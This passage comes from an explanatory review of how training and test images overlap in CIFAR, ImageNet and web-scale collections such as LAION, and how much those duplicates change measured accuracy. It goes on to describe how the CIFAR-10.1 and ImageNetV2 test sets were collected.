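An influence of 0.4 means networks get the test image right 40 percentage points more often when they have trained on image $i$. A training image's memorisation score is its influence on itself, which is high if networks get the image right only when they have trained on it.

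They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For any one image, about 2,800 of the networks had seen it and 1,200 had not, so the same runs gave estimates for all the images. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks.

They then selected same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 8.9% of its test images, and 1,641 in ImageNet, involving 2.9% of its validation images. Most of those test images depended on a single training image.

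Next they removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and trained a ResNet-50 without them 100 times. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images from the selected pairs it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the memorised images mostly helped the model classify the test images they were paired with.

Duplicates explain only some of this. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influences, and most of these showed very similar pictures that did not come from the same series. Many duplicates also have low influence. A copy has little influence if networks would classify the test image correctly without it, or if the training set holds another copy that remains when the first is removed.

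The experiment also makes it harder to say which part of a score is illegitimate. A classifier should recognise a rare kind of bee because the training set had one. If the test set repeats a training photograph of a bee, that is an accident of how people collected the data, but the network does much the same thing in both cases. Barz and Denzler exclude "very similar" pairs as well as copies because, they argue, such close matches rarely occur in real applications. How often they occur depends on the application. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) considers the opposite view, that copies of known malicious apps do turn up in use, so a test set that includes them may reflect how useful a detector is. The case for removing copies is stronger for CIFAR, whose scores serve mainly to compare methods.

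A later study, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), used an approximate measure of memorisation that takes less compute. It found that removing the least memorised ImageNet images hurt a ResNet-50 more than removing the most memorised ones, since the network learns the basics of each class from typical images. This doesn't contradict Feldman and Zhang, who compared memorised images with a random selection. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) made a similar comparison for networks trained without labels and also found that removing memorised images did more harm than removing random ones.

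### Did duplicates favour large networks?

Barz and Denzler also worried that duplicates might have biased which networks were published. All the networks they tested were large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network might recognise new images just as well but score lower because it failed to memorise the duplicates, and that lower score might have kept it from being published. Comparing published networks could not reveal this bias.

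Barz and Denzler's own results give little sign that larger networks gain more from duplicates. The smallest network in the table, ResNet-110, has about a twentieth of the parameters of the largest, yet it got every CIFAR-10 duplicate right. The two smallest networks lost the most percentage points on ciFAIR, but this is weak evidence because duplicates can hide more mistakes in a less accurate network. The relative rise in error is a fairer comparison, since it would be the same for all networks with perfect memory if the replacements were no harder than the other images. On CIFAR-100 it is slightly higher for the four large networks (12.9% to 13.7%) than for the two small ones (12.3% and 12.7%). This fits Barz and Denzler's concern, but the difference is small and could come from harder replacements as easily as from memorization.

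In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100 and computed Feldman's memorisation score for each size. Training accuracy reached about 100% at around 20 layers. The average memorisation score rose up to that depth, then fell slightly because deeper networks got better at images they had not seen. So on CIFAR-100, a penalty for failing to memorise should mainly affect networks with fewer than about 20 layers, at least among ResNets.

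Such a penalty could matter on CIFAR-100. A network that matched ResNet-110 on clean images but gained nothing from the duplicates would score about 2.3 points lower, more than the 1.8-point gap between ResNet-110 and Plain-11. On CIFAR-10 it would lose only about 0.15 points, or a little under half a point if Recht and colleagues' count is right.

Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Distilled networks had lower accuracy on their training images and higher accuracy on new ones, so they are a real example of what Barz and Denzler had in mind. But the drop in memorisation was almost entirely on ambiguous and wrongly labelled images. Nobody seems to have measured whether distillation also reduces memorisation of ordinary duplicates.

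Results from other kinds of data suggest that model size is a poor guide to how much a model gains from duplicates. *Training on test data* (2019) removed near-duplicates, about 6% of the test images, from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The four simple methods tested lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points of accuracy. A linear classifier lost the most, though it has far less room to memorise than the random forest, which lost the least. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers datasets of program files turned into pictures. On the five datasets where removing duplicates lowered accuracy, a method that looks up the single closest training image lost 17 to 34 points, and a convolutional network lost less. In the 2024 Android study, a random forest beat a neural network on the full test set only because it did better on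 the leaked apps, and the neural network did better on the rest.

The most systematic test, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), used tabular data. It added copies of test rows to the training data of up to 2,047 datasets and measured how much the scores of six methods rose. With 10% duplication, the average rise divided by its spread across datasets was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple method; 0.78 for XGBoost, a powerful method with built-in limits on how closely it fits single rows; 1.01 for plain nearest-neighbour lookup; and 1.11 for an unrestricted decision tree, which can fit every training row exactly. The rise was larger for methods that more readily store individual examples. Roth leaves open whether this is also true for images.

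If the gain from duplicates depends mainly on whether a network fits its training set, the CIFAR networks in Barz and Denzler's table would gain about equally, because all of them fit theirs. The effect on ImageNet is less clear. Lukasik and colleagues trained MobileNets, a family of compact networks, that never came close to fitting all the ImageNet training images, and their memorisation scores kept rising with size. A larger network may well gain more from a duplicate than a smaller one on ImageNet.

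## Duplicates in ImageNet and in web-scale training data

About 800 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in its training set. Unlike the duplicates in CIFAR, these copies lower scores, because each one has a different label in the two sets. Deleting them from the validation set raises a model's accuracy by 0.7 to 1 percentage point, so they cannot explain why models do worse on new test images. Larger training sets collected from the web contain copies of test images from many benchmarks, but in the studies described here these copies rarely changed an overall score by more than half a percentage point.

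### Identical images with different labels

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found the duplicates while studying the mistakes of a very large network. For each mistake they looked up the ten training images with the most similar feature vectors, and some of these were copies of the validation image. In all, 797 validation images (1.6%) have a duplicate in the training set at a pixel distance of zero. Of these, 34 appear there more than once, for a total of 831 training images. Earlier papers had reported the overlap, but Vasudevan and colleagues were the first to notice that the training and validation labels differ in every case.

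They conclude that the ImageNet team removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, much as the makers of Tiny Images had removed them only within each search word. Most of the copies belong to classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar dog breeds, or show something that fits more than one class. ImageNet's workers judged only whether a photograph showed one given category, so the same photograph could be accepted into two.

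Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, also counted 797 duplicates between sets, then searched within each set. In the training set, 5,836 images have an identical copy, nearly always under another class. The private test set has 89 identical pairs. The validation set has 29, and the two images in each pair always have different labels. A network gives identical images the same answer, so it must get at least one image in each of these 29 pairs wrong, which limits its validation accuracy to 99.94%.

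### Why a copy can lower a score

If the training set contains a photograph of a sled dog labelled "Siberian husky" and the validation set contains the same photograph labelled "malamute", a network that has memorised the training image will answer "Siberian husky" and be marked wrong. Duplicates with conflicting labels lower measured accuracy instead of inflating it.

To measure this, Vasudevan and colleagues removed the 831 copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Its accuracy on the 797 affected validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, or about 106 more correct answers, enough to add 0.2 points on the full validation set. Its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%, so it must have lost a similar number elsewhere, perhaps through chance differences between training runs. Their largest network, first trained on some three billion other images, gained only 2.6 points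 on the affected images, and its overall accuracy fell from 89.5% to 89.4%.

Kisel and colleagues deleted the 797 validation images instead of changing the training data. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions rather than on ImageNet's labels, rose from 84.61% to 85.27%.

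Deleting the validation images raises accuracy more than deleting the training copies because many of the images would be hard to score well on even without a copy. Based on the published figures, EfficientNetV2 got about 27% of the 797 images right and OpenCLIP about 44%. OpenCLIP had no conflicting ImageNet label to memorise, yet it did about as well on these images as the retrained ResNet-50. If two classes fit a photograph equally well, a model will pick the recorded one only about half the time. The conflicting copies lower accuracy further, from around 40% to 27%.

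Many of these mistakes are reasonable answers. Other researchers had listed every acceptable class for 20,000 of the validation images, including 320 of the 797. Vasudevan and colleagues checked the labels on the 331 training images that match these 320 and found that 219 labels, about two-thirds, were also acceptable for the validation image. When they counted any acceptable class as correct, the original ResNet-50 scored 80.1% on the duplicated images, not much below its 84.8% overall.

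### Near-duplicates and photographs from the same scene

Vasudevan and colleagues also found many near-duplicates of validation images in the training set. Some were cropped or resized versions of a validation image, and others were different photographs from the same scene or photo shoot. For one validation image of two dogs playing, all ten of the nearest training images show the same two dogs, each labelled as one of two breeds. For another, of a loudspeaker, eight of the ten nearest training images show the same equipment, and some of these are labelled "CD player" or "cassette player". They saw such cases often but could not estimate how many there are, because photographs from one scene can look quite different and similarity thresholds miss them.

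Four other teams counted duplicates between the two sets, each with its own definition. Kisel and colleagues compared images using features from the DINOv2 network and reviewed the candidates by hand. They counted altered copies and pictures of the same object taken from slightly different angles. Ramos and colleagues relied on their similarity threshold alone. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did the same with a different network in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* The fourth count is in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues at Google.

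| Audit | Exact | Near | Total | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolesnikov and colleagues | not separated | not separated | 879 | 1.8% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 797 | 269 | 1,066 | 2.1% |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | not separated | not separated | 1,336 | 2.7% |
| Ramos and colleagues | 789 | 891 | 1,680 | 3.4% |

Near-duplicates mostly have matching labels, so they tend to raise a network's accuracy. Of the 891 that Ramos and colleagues found, about 800 had the same label in both sets, and a ResNet-50 classified 96% of those correctly. Its accuracy was 80.37% on the full validation set, 81.18% without the exact duplicates and 81.00% without either kind. The exact duplicates lowered its accuracy by about 0.8 points, and the near-duplicates raised it by about 0.2. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, removing the smaller set of 269 near-duplicates changed accuracy by no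 more than 0.03 points.

Within the validation set, Recht and colleagues saw very few near-duplicates. Kisel and colleagues found 26 groups containing 69 images. They also noticed a different kind of repetition in the "planetarium" class, where 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network that learns to recognise this building gets two-thirds of the class right, but these are only 34 of the 50,000 validation images.

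### How many duplicates the ImageNet drop would need

One of the most accurate models that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9% on the ImageNet validation set and 72.2% on ImageNetV2, from which they had removed near-duplicates. The inflation formula gives the share of duplicates needed to explain this fall. Assume that the model classifies every duplicated image correctly and that its accuracy on the other validation images is the same as on ImageNetV2. Then

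$$0.829 = (1-d)\times 0.722 + d, \qquad d = \frac{0.829-0.722}{1-0.722} \approx 0.38.$$

About 38% of the validation images, or some 19,000, would have to be duplicates. The largest count in the table is 3.4%. Even if the model got all of those right, they would add only 0.6 points to its score.

In practice, the duplicates lower measured accuracy. Ramos and colleagues also tested a ResNet-152, whose accuracy rose from 82.83% to 83.52% when they removed the exact and near-duplicates. If the 82.9% model above behaves similarly, its drop on ImageNetV2 would be about 0.7 points larger when measured from a clean validation set.

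Uncounted photographs from the same scene leave some doubt. Feldman and Zhang found that 2.9% of validation images relied noticeably on a particular training image, but this is only a partial check, because their method can miss a scene that appears in many training photographs. A share of 38% still seems very unlikely. The scenes would have to cover more than a third of the validation set, and the network would have to classify all of those images correctly, even though the scenes that Vasudevan and colleagues describe often have conflicting labels.

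### Test images in larger training sets

Researchers first train many image classifiers on a much larger collection than the benchmark's own training set, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune some of these networks by continuing to train them on the benchmark's training images. Either way, the larger collection can contain test images even if the benchmark's own training set has no copies of them.

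Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, studied networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on twelve smaller datasets, and checked for test images that also appear in ImageNet's training set. They trained a network to detect copies and set its threshold low to miss very few duplicates, accepting some false alarms. It flagged 137 CIFAR-10 test images and 229 CIFAR-100 test images as present in ImageNet's training set. They regard these numbers as a worst case.

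Their best network scored 98.04% on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 98.02% without the 137 duplicates. It classified 99.27% of the duplicates correctly, only slightly more than the other images. On CIFAR-100 it scored 87.7% on the full test set and 87.5% without the duplicates. It did much better on the duplicates there, at 95.63%, but they made up only 2.3% of the test images.

Kolesnikov and colleagues ran a similar check on three pretraining sets of increasing size: the standard ImageNet training set; ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes; and JFT-300M, Google's collection of some 300 million images. In the standard ImageNet set they found 82 duplicates for CIFAR-10 and 136 for CIFAR-100. Both counts are lower than those of Kornblith and colleagues, which fits the view that the earlier numbers were a worst case. In ImageNet-21k they found duplicates of 687 test images from CIFAR-10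 and 890 from CIFAR-100.

Removing duplicates from the test sets lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The largest drop, from 91.2% to 90.7%, was on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 6,470 ImageNet validation images, almost 13% of the set, but removing those images from the validation set only changed accuracy from 87.8% to 87.9%. The share of test images with duplicates in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much those duplicates raise a network's score.

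### Overlap in the training data for CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying web text. It can classify images without training on a benchmark's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the image. If a test image was in the training data, it appeared with its web text rather than the benchmark's label.

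Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, measured the overlap between training and test images after training instead of removing test images beforehand. Removing them would have required knowing every future benchmark in advance, and each new one would have meant retraining or accepting an overlap of unknown effect. For each of 35 datasets, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches by hand and set a threshold. They then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the images below the threshold.

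Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. Overall accuracy rose by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those gains were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. By the inflation formula, CLIP was about five points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the rest.

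The largest overlap, 21.5%, was in Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. The overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues found that the training text for these duplicates often did not mention the location, so memorising the text would not have helped.

They also note that they could not check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million images, and that the overlapping images may be easier or harder than the others. In Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the "overlaps" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy on the overlapping examples was about 20 points lower than on the rest. In CIFAR-100, many matches were false alarms involving small birds or planes, which look alike at 32 by 32 pixels.

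### Retraining CLIP without the closest images

To find out why CLIP does so much better than ImageNet-trained networks on drawings and other unusual pictures, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained it without the training images that most resembled the test images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions that researchers use to build open versions of CLIP. LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of the ImageNet classes, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. The LAION-trained model's accuracy also rose with a sketch's similarity to the nearest training image, from 35% for sketches without a close match to as much as 69% for duplicates.

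They first reduced LAION to about 200 million images by removing repeats, then added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. The remaining collection was still very large, but it contained no closer match to any test image than ImageNet's training set did. They repeated this for six test sets and trained a new model from scratch each time.

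| Test set | Images removed (millions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.4 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 5.7 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 50.21% | 44.78% |

Accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on each of the other two test sets and by 5.4 points on sketches, so the removed images had helped there. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same validation accuracy, would score about 14% on the sketches. The retrained CLIP scored 44.78%, so close matches account for only a small part of its advantage.

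The result for the ImageNet validation set is less informative than it looks, because ImageNet's training images stayed in the collection along with their 1,336 near-duplicates. The team also ran the experiment without adding ImageNet's training set, and validation accuracy was 62.12% both before and after the removal.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, showed that the first experiment's pruning had left many renditions, such as sketches and paintings, in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, and found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned collection, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. CLIP's skill with sketches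 thus depends heavily on having seen other drawings, and much less on having seen near-copies of the test images.

### A search for leaked test images in LAION

In 2025, Ramos and colleagues searched more broadly for what they call leakage, across 20 parts of seven datasets. They counted two images as identical if the similarity of their CLIP features was at least 0.98, and as near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Every dataset had some overlap between its training and test images. They also found 10.67% of the test images from OpenImages in LAION, 9.60% of those from TextCaps, 4.64% from ImageNet, 4.59% from COCO and 1.81% from Flickr30k.

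They tested a version of CLIP trained on LAION to measure the effect. It correctly classified 54.18% of ImageNet validation images overall, 67.65% of the 2,281 images they flagged as leaked, and 53.54% of the rest. The flagged images raised the overall score by about 0.6 points. On Flickr30k, where the task was to find the right caption for a photograph, the model's first choice was correct for 45.6% of the identical images and 36.0% of the others. For near-identical images, the difference was within the variation between repeated samples.

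These comparisons probably overstate the effect of having seen an image, because photographs with close matches on the web may be more typical, and so easier to classify. Ramos and colleagues compared the leaked images with a random sample of the same size, which does not correct for this.

The count of 2,281 is also uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION for only 70 ImageNet validation images. The two teams' counts for ImageNet's own training set are fairly close, at 1,336 and 1,680, so a general difference in strictness seems unlikely to explain the thirtyfold gap. The gap may come from how they searched LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed features for the 377 million images they could still download. Ramos and colleagues used features published with the dataset, which did not fully match those from CLIP's official code, so they had to rescale their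 own images to compensate.

False matches are another possible cause. Ramos and colleagues measured their rate of about two false matches per ten million pairs on Flickr30k, which has only about 32,000 images. Comparing 50,000 validation images with 407 million LAION images makes about 20 trillion pairs. Even a rate a thousand times lower would produce some 4,000 false matches, more than the 2,281 images they flagged. The real rate on LAION must be lower still, but the Flickr30k test is not enough to determine how many of the flagged matches are genuine.

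### How developers handle test images

Developers can remove the overlapping images from the training data, remove them from the test data, or keep them and report their effect. Before training their main model, Kolesnikov and colleagues deleted every JFT-300M image that matched a test image in any of the benchmarks they planned to use, fewer than 50,000 images in total. The model's accuracy was not drastically different from that of a model trained on all of JFT-300M.

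*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) introduces a model that matches images with long captions and uses a copy detector to look for test images in its web training data. The procedure follows DataComp, a 2023 project on building training sets. The detector proposed 1,195 matching pairs, but a manual check confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 25,417 test images. Removing the 15 changed average results by at most 0.02 points for each of three models. An automatic count can therefore far exceed the true number of duplicates when the threshold is loose.

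The overlap was much larger in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on a model for searching images with Vietnamese text. Of the 558 test images in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning benchmark, 401 (71.9%) had near-duplicates in the training set, which came from a different Vietnamese dataset. The developers had too little Vietnamese training data to remove any, so they removed the duplicates from the test set instead. To make the remaining 157-image test set large enough, they added 1,305 images from KTVIC's training portion, which their model had not used. Scores on the new test set are less affected by duplicates but not comparable with earlier results on the original 558 images.

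## How the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were collected

Recht and colleagues went back to the sources of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and repeated, as closely as they could, the steps that had produced the original test images. They collected CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 images from Tiny Images, and ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs from Flickr. They finished choosing the images before measuring any classifier's accuracy on either set, so the scores could not influence the selection and the new sets remained an independent check on the models.

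The researchers collected new images from the original sources instead of testing the models on an existing collection such as Open Images, where a fall in accuracy would have been hard to interpret. Every collection has its own quirks, and cars and mobile phones have changed a good deal since the late 2000s, when both benchmarks were created. The researchers kept the new sets small, at about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10 and less than 1% of the size of ImageNet, because the original teams had already taken the images they wanted and those left behind might be harder on average.

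### CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search word in Tiny Images and listed the 25 most common words for each class. These 250 words account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The researchers left out the rarer words because the training set contained few such images, and including more of them could have accidentally made the new test set harder.

The search words matter because one class can contain very different-looking objects. "Stealth bomber" supplied about 9% of CIFAR-10's airplanes and "stealth fighter" another 8%, and neither looks much like an airliner. A new test set with only civil aircraft would have tested the models on a different mix from the one they were trained on. Trucks also vary, since fire trucks are mostly red and dump trucks are not. CIFAR-10.1 therefore has nearly the same share of images from each search word as CIFAR-10. For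 example, stealth bombers make up 0.94% of CIFAR-10.1 (19 images) and 0.92% of CIFAR-10.

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, calls the search word used to find an image an "extremely unreliable" label for it. Some of the cats in CIFAR-10 came from searches for "nougat" and "bedspread", and some of the automobiles from "gallery" and "door". Two graduate students who co-wrote the new study therefore labelled the new images and checked the labels, as the CIFAR team's student labellers and researchers had done for the original dataset.

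For the new CIFAR-10 test set, one author looked through the existing images for each search word, then chose new ones from the remaining Tiny Images pictures under that word. This author followed the original instruction sheet, which ruled out, for example, pictures with two objects of the class. A second author reviewed the roughly 9,000 candidates and removed any that were unclear or broke the instructions. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements are subjective. This left too few images for a few search words, so the first author went back for more. That author had to examine every available picture only for "alley cat", which supplied less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10. Tiny Images evidently still had usable pictures, although the students who selected the original images may have taken the clearest ones.

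The researchers then drew a random sample of the approved images, matching the proportions of the search words. They inspected each new image's nearest neighbours by eye and removed the image if it nearly duplicated any image in the CIFAR-10 training or test set. They also removed near-duplicates within the new set. After each round, they drew replacements for the same search words and checked again until they found no more near-duplicates.

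The researchers aimed for about 2,000 images in the new CIFAR-10 test set for two reasons. First, they were interested only in gaps between old and new accuracy of well over one percentage point, and 2,000 images are enough to detect those. A model that scores 90% on a set that size has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. Second, some search words had few suitable pictures left, so a larger set would have pushed the researchers towards doubtful ones.

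Limiting the set to 25 search words per class left ships at only 8% of CIFAR-10.1 instead of 10%, because the 5% of CIFAR-10 that these words miss contains a disproportionate number of ships. The team later built a balanced version with exactly 200 images per class, using the 50 most common words for each. In the dataset's repository, *CIFAR-10.1*, they report that the two versions share more than 90% of their images and recommend the balanced one for future work. Their main results use the earlier version. The choice makes little difference, since weaker models score only about 0.3 points higher on the balanced version and the best model's drop is the same on both.

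Recht and colleagues also trained ResNets to distinguish the old images from the new ones, using 1,600 images from each set, and tested them on 800 others. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An obvious difference in colour or framing would probably have produced a higher score. But 3,200 images is a small training set, so the test could easily have missed a subtler difference, such as a slightly larger share of awkward poses.

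### Searching Flickr for ImageNetV2

ImageNet had no equivalent of Tiny Images to draw from, so the team searched for new photographs. They imitated the validation set, partly because nearly all of it came from Flickr and partly because most published scores are for that set. For each class, they searched Flickr separately for each of its WordNet synonyms.

They chose photographs from the year between July 11, 2012 and July 11, 2013, which begins the day after the final public release of the 2012 competition data. They had also considered the period in which the ImageNet team collected its images, which would have avoided any change in what people photographed. But ImageNet might already have contained most of the good photographs from those years, and some of the rest might be near-duplicates of ImageNet images that would be hard to detect.

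Flickr can sort its results by relevance, "interestingness" or date. The team sorted by upload date because they suspected that the other two orderings might rely on machine-learning models trained on ImageNet. If so, the top results would mostly be pictures that such models already recognise, and the new test would be too easy.

At first they downloaded up to 100 images per class, divided equally among its synonyms. They expected about one in ten to be good enough, which would leave the ten per class they needed. Where a class fell short, they took further steps, one at a time:

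1. They added a word from the parent category to the search if that word appeared in the class's definition.
2. They raised the limit to 200 images.
3. They extended the period by a year, to July 2014.
4. They joined compound words, searching for "dialphone" instead of "dial phone".
5. They chose other search words by hand, including translations.

The ImageNet team had also added parent words to its search queries and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Recht and colleagues collected 208,145 candidate images, about 21 for every image in the finished set.

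### Selection frequency

Most of the candidate images were unusable. Some were blurry, some were paintings and some had nothing to do with the class. Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort them, as the ImageNet team had done.

The ImageNet team had adjusted the number of votes to the difficulty of the category. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images from each category. The team used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category for a given level of agreement, then collected votes on the remaining images until each reached a set level of confidence. An image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, and an image of a cat in general far fewer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), a study of how ImageNet's labels were produced, summarises the rule as a "convincing majority"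 of votes, with a separate threshold for each class.

For the new test set, each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one class, with the class's definition and a link to a Wikipedia page. Workers were asked to select every photograph that contained at least one object of that class, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, but not drawings or paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency.

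Every grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a similar class. The team used these to check for careless workers and to measure selection frequencies for old and new images with the same people doing the same task. They hid the images' web addresses and resized the new images to the most common validation size so that workers could not easily spot the old ones. The team collected judgements on at least 20 validation images per class, with an average selection frequency of 0.71.

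That average depends heavily on who judges the images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, repeated the task with 40 workers per image, admitted only workers who met certain qualifications, and changed the mix of images in each grid. The validation images they tested had an average selection frequency of about 0.85. Selection frequencies can therefore be compared safely only between images that the same group of workers judged under the same conditions.

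With ten workers, the selection frequency measured for a single image is also rough. Suppose 70% of all workers would select a photograph. The chance that six or seven out of ten will select it is about 47%, so more than half the time its measured frequency will be below 0.6 or at least 0.8.

### Removing near-duplicates

Sorting by upload date produced groups of similar images, because people upload many pictures of the same event at about the same time. The 2012 Olympics fell within the search period, and the "horizontal bar" class filled up with photographs of gymnasts. The validation set contains few such groups, so the team removed them from the candidates, along with near-duplicates of existing ImageNet images.

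For each candidate, they found the 30 nearest neighbours by each of three measures: pixel distance, SSIM, and distance between feature vectors from a pretrained VGG network. SSIM takes much longer to compute, so they used it to compare each candidate only with the other candidates and with ImageNet images from the five most closely related classes. They then inspected the pairs below a cut-off for each measure and removed the duplicates.

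Using a VGG network to suggest pairs of possible near-duplicates was a small exception to the rule of keeping classifiers out of the collection, because VGG networks were among the models tested later. People decided which images to remove, so the network is unlikely to have had much influence on the scores.

### Matching the validation set class by class

Recht and colleagues could not apply ImageNet's acceptance thresholds because the ImageNet team never published them. Jia Deng, one of ImageNet's creators, describes the method for computing them in his doctoral thesis but leaves out details such as the number of images it used. Even the original thresholds might not have suited a different group of workers. Recht and colleagues decided instead to choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

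Matching the overall average would not have been enough, because classes differ so much. Nearly everyone recognises an African elephant, and images in that class tend to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1. In the "nail" class, which means the metal fastener, many workers were thinking of fingernails, so the validation images had much lower frequencies. The team therefore matched each class separately:

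1. They sorted the class's judged validation images into five bins by selection frequency: below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.8 or above.
2. They calculated the share of the images in each bin.
3. They drew ten new images at random from the candidates, with the same shares from the same bins.

In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, 40% of the goldfish validation images have a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that bin. If a bin had too few candidates, the team took images from the next higher one. This affected only 0.8% of the new test set and made the test slightly easier, because images that more workers select are easier for models.

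The new set's average selection frequency was 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the validation images. The match within each class is less exact because the team estimated the shares from about 20 validation images, each counting for 5% of the class, and then had to round them to whole numbers out of ten.

This version is called MatchedFrequency, and it is what people usually mean by "ImageNetV2". The team also drew two other versions from the same candidates, both with higher selection frequencies.

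### The manual review

Finally, the researchers looked at every image, viewing the ten new images for each class next to ten random validation images from the same class. They removed wrong images, drawings, near-duplicates, and pictures that were blurry, heavily edited or badly obscured, or in which the object was very small. In one round, about half the "great white shark" images showed models in museums or statues outdoors. The validation set had fewer of these, so the researchers replaced some of them with images of live sharks.

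After each pass they drew replacements from the candidates, sometimes running another Flickr search first, and started again. They stopped after 33 rounds, when they found nothing more to change. Most rounds changed only a few images.

These choices were partly subjective, and the researchers accepted that they might move the new set further from the original because they considered correct labels more important. To see how much the review mattered, they saved the list of images at every round and, after finishing, measured a ResNet's accuracy on each version. The review had raised accuracy by about four percentage points, so the drop on ImageNetV2 would have been larger without it.

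Removing wrong and unclear images would be expected to produce this increase. Some of the removals went beyond the original rules. Workers had been asked to accept partly hidden objects, but the reviewers rejected the worst of those. If anything, this made the new test easier than a strict repetition would have been.

### Departures from the original process

The ImageNetV2 photographs are more recent than the original ImageNet photographs. Recht and colleagues expected this to matter little, because their search covered a much shorter period than ImageNet's collection. Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10.1, whose images come from the same download as the originals and so are no more recent. This gives their view some indirect support, since it shows that accuracy can drop without newer images, though newer images could still contribute to the drop on ImageNet.

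The workers who judged the images were also different. The ImageNet team employed over 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and the Mechanical Turk workforce of 2010 to 2012 could not be reassembled in 2018. The task looked slightly different too, because the original grid fitted on one screen, while the new one showed the images in more detail and required scrolling. Including validation images in every grid largely corrects for both changes, because any difference in the workers' habits affects old and new images alike.

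The missing thresholds are a more serious problem. Every validation image had already passed ImageNet's original vote, but the Flickr candidates had not. If ten workers give an old image and a new one the same middling score, that score is more likely to be too low for the old image, since earlier workers had already approved it. Engstrom and colleagues later argued that this flaw in the matching accounts for most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2.

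The new sets contain fewer near-duplicates than the old ones because Recht and colleagues searched for them more strictly. As far as they know, the ImageNet team looked for duplicates by pixel distance alone, as the CIFAR team did. The stricter search lowered accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set by less than one point. The effect on ImageNet is probably small too, because the researchers found very few near-duplicates when they looked through the original validation set.

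## How far accuracy fell and why models kept their order

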